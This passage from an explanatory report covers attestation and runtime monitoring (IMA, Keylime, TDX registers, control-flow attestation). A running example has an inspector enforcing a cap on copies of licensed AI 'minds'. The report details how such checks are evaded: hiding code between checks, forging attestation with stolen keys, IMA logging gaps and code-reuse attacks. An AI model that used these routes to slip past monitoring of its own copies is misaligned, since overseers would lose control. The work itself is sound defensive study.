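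Six checks an hour, spaced exactly 10 minutes apart, would catch every change that lasted 10 minutes or more. But an attacker who learned the timetable could install the unapproved program after each check and remove it before the next, so the program could run undetected for most of every hour.

Frequent checks also use up processor time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate how much their microcontroller would need to catch all temporary malware. They assume that the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself. The device must then measure itself at least once every million cycles of ordinary work, and each measurement of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles. That would leave less than 22% of the processor's time for ordinary work. They add that some malware would need far fewer cycles, such as malware that only switches an output on.

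All these figures hold only if a check finds the machine in the state it was in when the check was due, which may not happen if the attacker gets a warning. When a request arrives through software that the attacker controls, that software can hold the request briefly, restore the approved program and then pass the request on. The attacker then escapes detection every time, whether r is 1, 28 or 1,000. A deadline for the reply would help only if restoring the program took longer than the ordinary variation in network delay, which is unlikely over the internet.

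Some schemes avoid warning the software by having the device start its own measurements at times the software can't predict. The device either sends the results or stores them until the verifier requests them. The formula then applies again, as does the overhead of frequent measurement. But checking the launch digest of an SEV-SNP or TDX machine more often would not reveal later changes, because every report repeats the value measured at launch.

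### When the hardware changes after the check

The first of the five conditions for relying on an old launch digest is that the hardware keeps the host out of the protected memory. This can also stop being true after a check. Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers published four attacks that someone with physical access to a server's memory could carry out: BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail.

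BadRAM made a memory module report a false size to the processor. Some memory cells then had two addresses, or *aliases*, and an attacker could use the second address to get around the protection on the first. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack needed less than $10 of equipment. Wilke, one of the researchers, writes in his doctoral thesis that the team could forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. SGX and TDX already checked for aliases when the machine started, which protected them from this attack.

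AMD responded with firmware that performs a similar check. According to AMD's security bulletin on the attack, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, one bit of the attestation report now indicates that the check has finished "since the last system reset" and found no aliases. The inspector can read this bit in any later report, but the bit, like the launch digest, describes the machine at start-up.

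Battering RAM, an attack published in September 2025, exploited that. It used a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory. The board behaved normally while the machine started, so the check found no aliases. It later began redirecting protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk abstract about the work, confirms that creating aliases at runtime defeats the firmware defences that followed BadRAM. The attack worked against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, where much of the team works, puts the cost of the board at under 50 euros and warns that a maintenance worker, for example, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

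WireTap and TEE.fail only observed the traffic between processor and memory. They created no aliases, so an alias check could not detect them. Both exploited encryption that turns the same data into the same encrypted value each time, which lets an observer learn to recognise some of the values. WireTap targeted SGX on DDR4 servers, and Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use the method against the keys that sign attestation reports.

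The same group then extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, a summary of that work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's attestation system fully trusted (status "UpToDate"). With such a key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports for software that ran with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000.

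AMD and Intel both replied that their products don't promise to resist physical attacks. AMD offers no fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM, or in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves the company's position unchanged. For Battering RAM, Intel points to an optional mode on some newer processors that adds a cryptographic integrity check to encrypted memory. It recommends this mode against attacks that use aliases but makes no similar claim about attacks that only observe memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has told them that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

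Attackers don't always need physical access. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack on SEV-SNP, exploited a short gap while the system was setting up its protections, and let them forge attestation.

A stolen attestation key is worse for the inspector than a temporary loss of isolation. After opening one server once to get the key, the host could answer every later challenge with a valid report, even if the software in the report was not running anywhere. For example, it could report ten licensed copies on protected machines and run thirty on unprotected ones.

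Chuang and colleagues describe two responses that some operators are now adopting: verifying that the hardware is in a secure data centre, and accepting reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. Intel similarly advises anyone who relies on a report to find out how well the platform is physically protected. But if the host extracted a key from a server already on the inspector's list, the forged reports would appear to come from that server and would pass. A list therefore helps only if somebody other than the host has guarded those servers the whole time.

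If the machines have to stay in the host's building, the inspector could seal each case and check the seal at every visit. An intact seal would be evidence that nobody has changed the hardware since a known date, which is the kind of evidence RATA's slot gives about program memory. She would have to look inside each case before sealing it, because a board like the one in Battering RAM could already be installed but not yet switched on.

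## What happens to code loaded after launch?

A server keeps loading programs, libraries and drivers for as long as it runs. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) point out that basic attestation of a confidential virtual machine covers only its state at launch, and mostly its hardware and firmware, while kernels, drivers and applications are loaded later. The capped host's engine is an application, so it may be missing from the launch digest.

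RATA's record of the last write is of little use on a busy server. The usual alternative is to hash each piece of code as it is loaded, keep a list of the hashes, and let the verifier decide which are acceptable.

### How Linux measures a file before running it

Linux does this with a part of its kernel called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Suppose someone starts an engine on a server that has IMA switched on:

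1. The kernel receives the request to execute the engine's file and looks for a matching rule in IMA's policy. A typical rule covers every file that anyone executes.
2. The kernel reads the file and hashes it.
3. It adds an entry to a log in ordinary memory. The entry contains the file's hash and its path, meaning its name and directory.
4. It hashes the entry and extends a TPM register with the result, as in measured boot.
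5. It starts the engine.

Like measured boot, IMA records a malicious program's hash in the register before the program starts running. If the program then takes over the kernel, it can stop IMA from recording whatever comes next, but it can't remove its own entry.

The log's first entry summarises the registers the machine filled during start-up, so the log continues the chain that began with the firmware. When the inspector sends a challenge, the TPM signs it together with the register's current value, and the server sends her the signature and the log. She then *replays* the log by extending a simulated register with each entry in turn, and compares the final value with the signed one.

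The toy rule from measured boot triples the register's old value, adds the new number, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the server runs three programs: the approved engine (14), an unlicensed engine (33) and a backup program (52). The register goes from 0 to 14, then 75, then 77, and the TPM signs 77. A host that wants to hide the unlicensed engine might edit the log before sending it.

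| Log that the host sends | Values in the replay | Matches 77? |
|---|---|---|
| All three entries | 14, 75, 77 | Yes |
| Unlicensed engine deleted | 14, 94 | No |
| Unlicensed engine replaced by an approved program (20) | 14, 62, 38 | No |
| Backup program deleted | 14, 75 | No |

If the values don't match, the inspector knows that the log is false but not which program is missing, so she can only treat the server as non-compliant. In the last row, the replay ends at 75, which was the register's value before the backup program ran. If the TPM signed 75 for an earlier challenge, the host could try sending that signature with the shortened log, but the signature would contain the wrong challenge.

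Other ways of summarising a log can be weaker. A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in Linux games, found that a standard tree gives the same value for the log A, B, C as for A, B, C, C. Including each entry's position in its hash removed the collision.

The host can also erase the whole log and clear the register by restarting the server. The inspector then needs her own copy of the earlier log. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a system that keeps past evidence so that auditors can replay it later. The system also allows "what if" checks. If the inspector learned in March that an engine she approved in January was defective, she could replay the old logs against a corrected list to find the servers that had run it.

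Keeping copies has become more important because servers can now delete entries legitimately. A log grows until the next restart, and a June 2026 change to the Linux kernel lets an administrator save memory by removing entries that a verifier has already checked. Suppose the inspector checks the first two entries in the example and the server then deletes them. The next log contains only the backup program, so she has to start her replay from 75 to reach 77. Another inspector who starts from 0 would get 52, which would raise a false alarm.

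### The four runtime registers in Intel TDX

A confidential virtual machine needs a protected register that its host can't control. TDX provides four, which the guest can extend after launch. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describe their usual contents:

| Register | Usual contents | Usual writer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Data about the virtual firmware, such as its configuration | Virtual firmware |
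| 1 | Operating-system code, such as the kernel | Virtual firmware |
| 2 | Boot configuration, such as the kernel's options and temporary file system | Virtual firmware |
| 3 | Events after start-up, including those that applications trigger | Monitoring software in the guest |

This division is a convention. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists all four registers as writable from version 6.16 onwards, while MRTD, the launch measurement, is read-only. Guest software accesses each register through a special file. Reading the file returns the register's value, and writing 48 bytes (the length of a SHA-384 hash) extends the register. The TDX module calculates the new value, so no program in the guest can set a register to an arbitrary value.

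The host can't write to these registers, but the guest can run code without recording it. If nobody has installed software that extends register 3, it stays the same whatever the guest runs. An inspector who sees an unchanged register 3 therefore needs evidence from MRTD and registers 0 to 2 that the guest contained a kernel or monitor that would have extended it.

SEV-SNP's report has no such registers. A guest can instead use a *virtual TPM*, software that imitates the chip. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, a virtual TPM can run at the guest's highest privilege level, where a compromised kernel can't reach it. But virtual TPMs generally give weaker guarantees than physical ones, partly because many store their data in a file on the host. The review also found that every major cloud provider retains control over critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. If the capped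 host supplied the virtual TPM, the inspector would be relying on the host's software for evidence against the host.

### Checking the log continuously

Keylime, an open-source system, automates these checks across many servers. An *agent* on each server collects the IMA log and the TPM's signature. A *registrar* confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and a *verifier* on another machine compares the log with a list of acceptable files. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the verifier evaluates new evidence at each periodic attestation. Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* says that if even one measured file is missing from the list, the server enters a failed state.

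In tests for *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in under one second. It then revoked the server's keys for encrypted connections, and the other servers had cut that server off after about three seconds. The unapproved program was already running by then, because IMA records a file and starts it without waiting for Keylime to check it. IMA can block files that fail a local check, but the remote verifier isn't involved in that decision.

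A log also keeps evidence of software that runs only between checks. If checks come at random moments, once an hour on average, and show only the software present at the time, an unapproved engine that runs for 10 minutes has an 85% chance of being missed. If IMA logs the engine, the entry remains after the engine stops, so checking less often delays the response but doesn't make detection less likely. This assumes that the kernel recorded the engine accurately and that somebody collects the log before a restart.

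False alarms are a serious problem in practice. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made Keylime's attestation fail. An update replaces many files at once, and the verifier's list doesn't yet contain their new hashes. If the verifier cuts off every server that fails, a routine security update could interrupt licensed minds that have broken no rule.

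The same experiments found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade detection. Sasaki and colleagues report that generating the list of acceptable files dynamically reduces both problems, although somebody still has to monitor the servers continuously. The capped host's inspector would also want to know who controls how the list is generated, because a host that could add files by calling them updates could approve its own engine.

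### Programs that run without a new entry

IMA's optimizations create some ways to evade it. Hashing a large file each time someone opened it would be slow, so IMA keeps a record of which files it has measured and normally measures a file again only if it has changed. It also keeps a table of earlier log entries to avoid adding duplicates.

Wang (2025), a University of Illinois researcher who tested Keylime with IMA, reported two consequences to the kernel's developers. One involves directories that Keylime is configured to ignore. If an attacker runs a program in such a directory, IMA logs it but Keylime ignores the entry. The attacker can then move the program to a directory that Keylime checks, within the same file system, and run it again. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no new entry, so Keylime raises no alert.

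IMA can also miss a return to an old version. If a server updates a program from version 1 to version 2, the log contains both. If an attacker then puts the vulnerable version 1 back at the same path, IMA doesn't add a new entry. Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that an update normally creates a new file, which IMA measures on first use. Wang answered that in tests the restored version produced no entry even when it was a new file. This is probably because its hash and path match version 1's entry in IMA's table of earlier entries.

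Zohar said that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set time, but that nobody had submitted the code. One of the June 2026 changes may help with restored versions, because it lets a server empty the table when it deletes old log entries. A restored version should then appear in the log again. The change probably wouldn't help with the moved file, which IMA has already marked as measured.

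Other programs never reach the log because the policy excludes them. Keylime's demonstration policy makes IMA skip tmpfs, a file system that exists only in memory, so an attacker could run a program from there without leaving an entry. IMA can also miss a script if someone passes it to an interpreter as data.

The log's handling of duplicates is a particular problem for a cap on copies. Whether the host starts the approved engine once or thirty times from the same file, the log contains a single entry. That entry shows that the engine has run since the last restart, but not whether it is running now or how many copies there are.

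### Libraries, patches and other late arrivals

IMA can easily measure an executable file because the kernel can hash the whole file before running it. Code can also be loaded into a running program, the kernel, or the software that takes the measurements. The table shows what records each kind of loading and whether an attacker could control the recorder beforehand.

| Late arrival | Record | Recorder | Could an attacker control the recorder first? |
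|---|---|---|---|
| Shared library | File hash, if the policy covers libraries | Kernel | Yes, by taking over the kernel |
| Kernel module | File hash, if the policy covers modules | Kernel | Yes, and a malicious module can falsify later records |
| Just-in-time compiled code | None | None | Not applicable |
| Live patch to the kernel | Hash of the module that contains the patch | Kernel | Yes |
| Late enclave page or guest memory | None of the contents, unless the software inside adds one | Enclave or guest | Yes, by exploiting the enclave or guest |
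| TDX module update | Security version in later quotes | TDX platform | Only through a flaw in the platform itself |
| IMA policy change | New rules and the policy in force, on kernels with the August 2026 changes | Kernel | Yes |

*Shared libraries* are files of code that several programs use. The kernel can hash a library when a program loads it for execution, much as it hashes the program itself. Listing the acceptable libraries is harder because a program may choose some of them only while it runs, which, as Sasaki and colleagues note, makes it difficult to identify all the code in advance. For example, an engine might load different mathematical libraries on different types of processor, and the inspector's list would have to include them all.

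*Kernel modules*, such as drivers, become part of the kernel once they load. IMA can hash a module before it loads, so a malicious module leaves a log entry if the kernel was sound at that point. The module may then control the kernel that writes every later entry, so the inspector can rely on the log up to and including the module's entry, but not after it.

Linux can also use a feature called kexec to start a replacement kernel without going back through the firmware. The TPM's registers keep their values when this happens, so the old kernel passes its log to the new one. Without that log, the verifier couldn't account for those values. IMA's policy can include a rule to measure the replacement kernel before it starts.

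*Just-in-time compilation* produces machine code while a program runs. The compiler writes the code into memory and executes it, so the kernel never opens a new executable file and IMA has nothing to log. At most, the log contains the compiler's hash. Even if something hashed the generated code, the inspector might have no reference value to compare it with, because the output can depend on the program's input and on the code's location in memory. The compiler could log what it generates, but an attacker who exploited the compiler could falsify that log.

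*Live patches* replace functions in a running kernel without a restart. Linux packages them as kernel modules, so IMA can record the hash of the patch. But administrators can switch a patch off later, and IMA's entry doesn't show whether the patch is still active. Ordinary programs are more exposed, because someone with enough privileges can use a debugging tool to write new instructions into a running program's memory without creating a new file for IMA to hash.

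Pages added after launch raise a similar problem for enclaves. On SGX processors that allow them, a new page starts out filled with zeros, and the enclave has to accept it before using it. The enclave can then write code into the page without changing MRENCLAVE. A TDX guest also has to accept memory before its kernel uses it. According to the Linux kernel's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the firmware typically accepts 512 megabytes before the kernel starts and leaves the rest for later. Acceptance stops the host from adding a page unnoticed, but it doesn't record what the guest puts there. A TDX guest could hash late code into register 3. That record is useful if the code that does the hashing was in the launch measurement and nobody has exploited it since.

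### When the measuring software changes

The host can replace the TDX module while trust domains are running. Its kernel passes the new module to a separate loader, which runs in the same protected processor mode as the current one and installs the replacement. According to the kernel's documentation, the update should have almost no visible effect on the trust domains. The main exception is in the quote, which has a fixed field for the module's security version at the trust domain's launch and another for the version now running.

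Suppose a guest starts under version 5 of the module and the host installs version 6 on Wednesday. A quote taken on Friday shows 5 in one field and 6 in the other. The inspector can see that the guest spent some time under version 5, which matters if version 5 had a flaw that could have exposed the guest. The two fields don't show when the update happened or whether the host ran another version in between. The host can't update indefinitely, because the platform's update log has limited space and only a restart frees more. After a restart, the machine goes back to the copy of the module in its firmware, which may be older.

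An update to IMA's policy is riskier because the policy determines what IMA records. Linux can require new policies to be signed, but not every server enables this. Without it, a program with administrator rights can write new rules directly, and until recently IMA could load them without measuring them. An attacker might use this to exempt a directory and run an unlicensed engine from it, leaving no sign of either step.

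Developers addressed this in August 2026 with two changes to the kernel. If the existing policy contains a suitable rule, IMA now hashes the text of new rules before interpreting them, whether or not it accepts them. It can also record the complete policy once it takes effect. As in measured boot, IMA records the new policy's rules under the old policy before they take effect. A kernel that an attacker already controls could skip these measurements, and servers with older kernels don't have either change.

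On some machines, IMA also leaves a gap because it starts before the TPM is ready and then runs without a protected register. Another August change can delay IMA until the TPM is available, but IMA may then miss files that the kernel reads in the meantime. The first log entry has a different name after a delayed start, so a verifier can at least see that IMA started late.

Most of these records depend on the kernel, which is also one of the most likely targets of an attack. *PS-UIE* (2026) gives the job to a separate monitor inside a confidential virtual machine. The monitor accepts only signed policies and checks a number in each one so that nobody can reinstall an old policy. This protects the policies better than IMA does on a server that accepts unsigned ones, but the inspector has to trust the monitor.

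### PDRIMA: measuring inside a trusted environment

Many phones and small devices have Arm processors with *TrustZone*, which separates Linux and ordinary applications from a protected side of the machine. The protected side has its own small kernel and runs sensitive services called trusted applications. Researchers have often put a monitor there to watch Linux. Mao and Chang (2025) argue in *PDRIMA* that the protected side needs monitoring too, because attackers have exploited flaws in its kernel and applications.

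PDRIMA puts an equivalent of IMA inside the protected kernel. It hashes that kernel at start-up and each trusted application when it loads, then records the results in a log and in four software registers. The registers hold measurements of the kernel, its built-in components, the applications and selected events. A reference list gives each application's expected hash and oldest acceptable version. PDRIMA can therefore reject restored old programs like those IMA failed to log in Wang's tests.

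The policy is part of the protected kernel's signed image, so changing a rule means building and signing a new kernel. An attacker can't simply write a new rule, as they could on some Linux servers. But PDRIMA skips any event that no rule covers.

PDRIMA also measures code again after it has loaded. It does this when

T_current − T_last > Interval

where T_last is the time of the last measurement. PDRIMA hashes the code again and compares the result with the hash from loading. If they differ, it can raise an alarm or block the request that the application was making. An attacker who changes the code and restores it between two measurements would still escape, and Mao and Chang exclude such TOCTOU attacks from the threats they consider.

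These repeated measurements cover only the parts of a program that should stay the same. They leave out working data and would also leave out code generated by a just-in-time compiler. For an engine, they could confirm that the program was intact, but not that it was running the licensed mind.

PDRIMA comes closer to recording behaviour by intercepting selected requests to the protected kernel and hashing a description of each request, its parameters and its result. This could show, for example, that an application made a request to read a stored key, but not which of the application's instructions led to the request.

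On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer, PDRIMA increased the protected kernel's start-up time from 285 to 376 milliseconds. Loading a 51-kilobyte application took 63 milliseconds without measurement, 80 with it, and 88 when PDRIMA also compared the hash with the reference list. Mao and Chang's experiments did not test PDRIMA's resistance to attack.

PDRIMA keeps its registers in the memory of the protected kernel it measures, and the key that signs its reports comes from that kernel's image. An attacker who took over the protected kernel could therefore probably change the registers and sign a false report. IMA with a physical TPM avoids this weakness because the TPM is separate from the kernel. An attacker who took over Linux could stop new entries but couldn't rewrite the old ones.

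### The same code after an exploit

IMA and the TDX runtime registers repeat load-time measurement for each new piece of code, and PDRIMA's timer repeats it for code that has already loaded. Keylime collects and evaluates such measurements, but according to *TPM-Attest*, Keylime doesn't inspect the memory of running programs. Apart from PDRIMA's records of certain requests, none of these mechanisms observes what the code does.

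Suppose that on Wednesday an attacker sends the engine a malformed message, exploiting a bug that makes the engine skip the check on how many copies are running. The attacker adds no file and changes no instruction, so the IMA log is the same on Friday as it was on Tuesday, and hashing the engine again gives the approved value.

Some tools do examine the state of running software. *LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2013) describes a tool that inspects a running Linux kernel's important data structures and compares them with a model of how the kernel should behave. It could detect, for instance, that a table of functions pointed somewhere it shouldn't. But somebody has to build a precise model first, which is feasible for parts of a kernel, and perhaps for an engine's counter of running copies, but much harder for the changing contents of a mind.

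## How does control-flow attestation record what a program did?

An attacker who can't add code to a machine can often make the existing code run in a different order. When one function calls another, the processor stores a *return address*, the place where it should resume afterwards, in a region of memory called the stack. Programs written in C or C++ may copy an incoming message onto the stack without checking its length. A message that is too long then overwrites the return address, and when the function finishes, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose.

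Attackers once used this trick to jump to new code inside the message. Most processors can now refuse to execute anything stored as data, so attackers switched to *code reuse*. In its best-known form, return-oriented programming, the attacker searches the program for short fragments that each end in a return instruction. One fragment might load a number, and another might store it. The attacker's message contains a list of the fragments' addresses, and each return instruction jumps to the next address on the list. *Control-Flow Attestation*, a survey by Sha, Shepherd and colleagues (2024), notes that such chains can carry out any computation.

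None of this changes the program's bytes, so every hash of the program still matches its reference value. *Control-flow attestation* adds evidence about the order in which the code ran. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) described the first such scheme, and the survey by Sha and colleagues covers 31 schemes.

### Drawing a program as a graph

A *control-flow graph* maps the routes a program can legitimately take. Each node is a block of instructions that always run in sequence, and each edge is a permitted jump from the end of one block to the start of another.

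Suppose the capped host's engine handles each message in four blocks:

1. Read the message and check whether an administrator sent it.
2. Carry out an administrator's command, such as raising the limit on copies.
3. Answer an ordinary request.
4. Send a reply.

The graph has four edges: 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4. A message from an administrator follows the path 1, 2, 4, and any other message follows 1, 3, 4.

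Suppose block 3 doesn't check the length of requests. An attacker who isn't an administrator sends an overlong request, which overwrites a return address and makes the processor jump from block 3 to block 2. The engine follows the path 1, 3, 2, 4 and raises the limit for the attacker. Every instruction it executed belongs to the approved program, but the graph has no edge from 3 to 2.

### One hash for a whole path

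C-FLAT summarises a path in the same way that measured boot summarises a start-up sequence. At each branch, it computes

H_i = H(H_prev, N_i)

where N_i identifies the block that has just finished and H_prev is the previous result, which starts at zero. The toy rule used earlier for measured boot (triple the old value, add the new number, keep the last two digits) gives these results for the engine:

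| Path | Final hash | Toy values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 (administrator) | H(H(H(0, N1), N2), N4) | 1, 5, 19 |
| 1, 3, 4 (ordinary request) | H(H(H(0, N1), N3), N4) | 1, 6, 22 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 (attack) | H(H(H(H(0, N1), N3), N2), N4) | 1, 6, 20, 64 |

The verifier works out the values 19 and 22 in advance. If the device reports 64, the program took a path that isn't in the graph. If it reports 19, the path was legitimate, but the verifier also learns that the engine carried out an administrator's command. She can then ask whether anyone authorised it.

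A full exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier computes the hash of each legitimate path and stores the results.
2. She sends a challenge that names the part of the program to attest.
3. The device runs that part. A tool has already rewritten the program so that each branch instruction first jumps to a short routine, which passes on where the branch came from and where it leads.
4. Measuring code on the protected side of TrustZone extends the hash and lets the program continue.
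5. When the program finishes, the measuring code signs the result together with the challenge.

The verifier still needs an ordinary hash of the program, because otherwise an attacker could alter the code unnoticed and remove the added jumps. C-FLAT also assumes that the processor won't execute data.

Finding all the legitimate paths is hard for most programs, and Abera and colleagues limited themselves to small embedded ones. Their tool ran the program on a set of inputs and recorded the resulting hashes. The hash of any legitimate path not taken in these runs would be missing, so the verifier would wrongly flag that path as an attack.

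### Loops and returns

Loops multiply the number of paths. Suppose the engine works through a queue of up to ten messages, each from an administrator or an ordinary user. A queue of ten can produce 2^10 = 1,024 paths, and shorter queues bring the total to 2,047. With a single running hash, the verifier would need a reference value for each path.

C-FLAT instead treats each pass through a loop as a small separate program. It saves the hash from before the loop, starts a new hash from zero for each pass, and counts how many times each result occurs. After the loop, it resumes from the saved hash. If the queue held three administrators' commands and seven ordinary requests, the toy report would contain the pairs (19, 3 times) and (22, 7 times). The verifier needs only two reference values for the loop, but she can't tell what order the messages came in. If the program enters a loop at several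 stages, C-FLAT keeps separate counts for each stage.

An attacker can make a function return to the wrong caller using only edges in the control-flow graph. Suppose blocks 2 and 3 both call a function that writes to an event log. The function must be able to return to either block, so the graph contains both return edges. An attacker could then call the function from block 3 and make it return to block 2. To detect this, C-FLAT gives each call and its matching return the same index during the analysis, and accepts only paths in which the indices match.

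### The syringe-pump test

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on Open Syringe Pump, an open-source device that dispenses measured amounts of fluid. They moved its control program to a Raspberry Pi 2 and ran it without an operating system. The program had 13,000 instructions, and its control-flow graph had 332 edges, including 20 loops.

The report was at most 1,527 bytes when a user set the quantity of fluid, and at most 1,179 bytes when the pump moved. Most of the program's variation was in the loop counts. The final hash for each action was the same for every quantity, because a larger dose only made the pump run one loop more times.

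Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed 0.5 ml, 2.4 seconds for 1 ml and 4.8 seconds for 2 ml. At typical medical flow rates each dose takes an hour, so Abera and colleagues calculate an overhead of 0.03% to 0.13%. The percentages are low because the pump spends nearly all of that hour waiting for its motor. A program that computes continuously has no such idle time, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of branches, so the same percentages can't be assumed to hold for larger programs.

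The researchers then attacked the pump in three ways. First, they chained together reused code fragments to make it dispense fluid that nobody had requested, which produced an unknown hash. Second, they corrupted a quantity so that it dispensed the wrong amount, which showed up in the number of times the dispensing loop ran. Third, they altered a table that the program uses to recognise key presses, so that it registered a key nobody had pressed. The loop count showed which key the program had registered.

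Only the chain of code fragments took a path that the graph did not allow. To detect the other two attacks, the verifier had to know how much fluid the user wanted or that nobody had touched the keypad. The inspector would similarly need her own record of authorised commands to make full use of the engine's report.

### Why later designs send a full log

A single hash is easy to store and send, but the verifier can't recover the path from it. She has to list every legitimate path and compare the hashes. A program with 20 two-way branches in a row has just over a million paths, and one with 40 has about a trillion. C-FLAT's handling of loops removes some of this growth, but not the growth from ordinary branches. If the hash matches none on her list, she learns that something went wrong but not where.

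Many later designs therefore record the branches. The review *SoK: Integrity, Attestation, and Auditing of Program Execution* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) lists LiteHAX, OAT, ACFA and TRACES among the systems that keep a trace from which the verifier can recover the path. For the attack on the engine, the trace would be 1→3, 3→2, 2→4. The verifier can see from it that the illegal jump came from block 3, and she needs a copy of the graph rather than a list of every path through it.

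Logs take up much more room. In Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes's *ACFA* (2023), a design for the same kind of microcontroller as RATA, each log entry contains a 16-bit source address and a 16-bit destination address. In a test, a syringe-pump program produced 3.6 kilobytes of log, on a class of device that may have only 4 kilobytes of working memory. ACFA therefore splits the log into slices. Whenever the memory reserved for the log fills up, the device sends the contents and reuses the space. With half a kilobyte reserved, the pump program's log took nine reports to send.

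ACFA detects branches with a circuit, so the program needs no added instructions and recording an entry takes no extra time. The circuit increases the microcontroller's logic by about 19%. The researchers also built a version that hashes the path, which needed nearly twice as much extra logic (510 cells against 275) and more than four times as many extra registers. On this chip, a log needs less extra hardware than a hash but more memory and network traffic.

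Designs for existing chips have to add instructions to the program instead, which can slow it considerably. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024) measured the slowdown from their design, *TRACES*, on a commercial Arm microcontroller. The running time of a program for an ultrasonic sensor rose from 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds. Its log was only 56 bytes, because TRACES can store a simple loop as one entry with a count. A program that searches a sorted list went from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds, about 22 times as long, and produced a log of 12,900 bytes.

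The log also has to be out of the attacker's reach. TRACES keeps it on the protected side of TrustZone. ACFA's circuit resets the chip if any software tries to write to the log. *Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020) needs only one piece of special hardware, which proves that a particular program ran and produced a particular output, including the log. The design detects any attempt by the program to overwrite an entry, and the hardware marks the proof as invalid if other software interferes.

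### What the verifier does with a log

When the verifier receives a log, she first checks the MAC or signature, which covers the program's hash, the log and her challenge. She then checks that each jump in the log is an edge in the program's control-flow graph. To check returns, she can keep a *shadow stack*, which is a list of return addresses. For every call in the log, she adds the correct return address to the list. For every return, she compares the destination with the latest address on the list, then removes that address.

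A program may calculate the destination of a call while it runs, for instance by looking up a function in a table, and it can be hard to determine in advance which destinations are legitimate. A verifier that allows too many destinations misses attacks, while one that allows too few raises false alarms.

Researchers have put much less work into verifying the evidence than into producing it. Ammar and colleagues found that most papers either leave the verifier for future work or give it simple checks, such as comparing the log with the control-flow graph. They knew of only two alternatives. One produces a cryptographic proof that the program's path follows the graph, which a third party can check without seeing the path. The other trains a neural network on earlier logs. They concluded that nobody had yet shown in practice that analysing logs remotely uncovers complex attacks and their causes.

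*On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, 2024) presents SABRE, a system that uses this evidence to detect an attack and find the instruction that corrupted the return address or other control data. SABRE then generates a patch for the program without needing the source code. It can patch two common kinds of memory error, buffer overflows and the use of memory the program has already released.

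### Getting the evidence off a compromised device

An attacker who controls the program may also control the software that sends the report, and can withhold it. This doesn't matter much for attestation, because the verifier treats a device that doesn't report as compromised. But without the log, the verifier can't find the flaw that let the attacker in, and the same attack may work again after a restart.

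*Runtime auditing* adds a guarantee that the evidence arrives. ACFA was the first design to offer this, using a modified chip, and TRACES does it on chips that are already on sale. A run under TRACES goes as follows:

1. The protected side hashes the program, makes its memory read-only, switches off ordinary interrupts and sets a timer.
2. The program runs, and its branches add entries to the log.
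3. The protected side takes over when the timer runs out, the program finishes or the log is full. The program can't prevent this.
4. The protected side sends a report and keeps resending it until it receives an authenticated reply from the verifier.
5. The reply tells it to continue the program, end the run or repair the device. A repair might mean erasing the working data, installing a corrected program or shutting down.

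An attacker can't suppress the log by crashing the device, because on restart the protected side always starts first, finds the unfinished run and sends its log before anything else can happen.

No design can deliver a report over a broken connection, so the guarantee is that the program stays paused until the report gets through. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) confirms that current designs pause the device while they wait for the verifier. Caulfield and colleagues describe a looser version of TRACES that lets the program continue until the next timer fires and then sends both logs, but this gives an attacker more time to do harm.

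Under the strict version, the capped host would gain nothing by blocking reports, because a disconnected engine would stop. But every licensed mind on the machine would also pause whenever the network or the inspector's server failed. ACFA and TRACES, like C-FLAT, don't cover physical attacks.

### Is it enough to attest that bad branches are blocked?

*Control-flow integrity* is an older defence that works on the machine itself. Before a program makes a jump whose destination could vary, a check compares the destination with a list or rule derived from the graph and typically stops the program if the destination isn't allowed. Ammar and colleagues compare control-flow integrity to secure boot, which prevents bad code from starting, and control-flow attestation to the remote attestation of what a machine has loaded.

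This suggests a simpler plan for the inspector. The engine's developer builds control-flow integrity checks into the program, and the load-time measurement covers them with the rest of the code. A matching hash then shows that the engine will block illegal jumps. The inspector needs no log, so the host doesn't have to pause the engine to send one. The checks also act before an attack succeeds, whereas a log helps only after the illegal jump has happened. Some Intel and Arm processors already have features that support such checks.

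The plan depends on how good the checks are, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Ammar and colleagues describe several weaknesses:

- Nobody has a general method for computing the exact graph of a complex program, so practical checks allow some jumps that the program should never make. An attack called Control Jujutsu used this slack against the web servers Apache and nginx.
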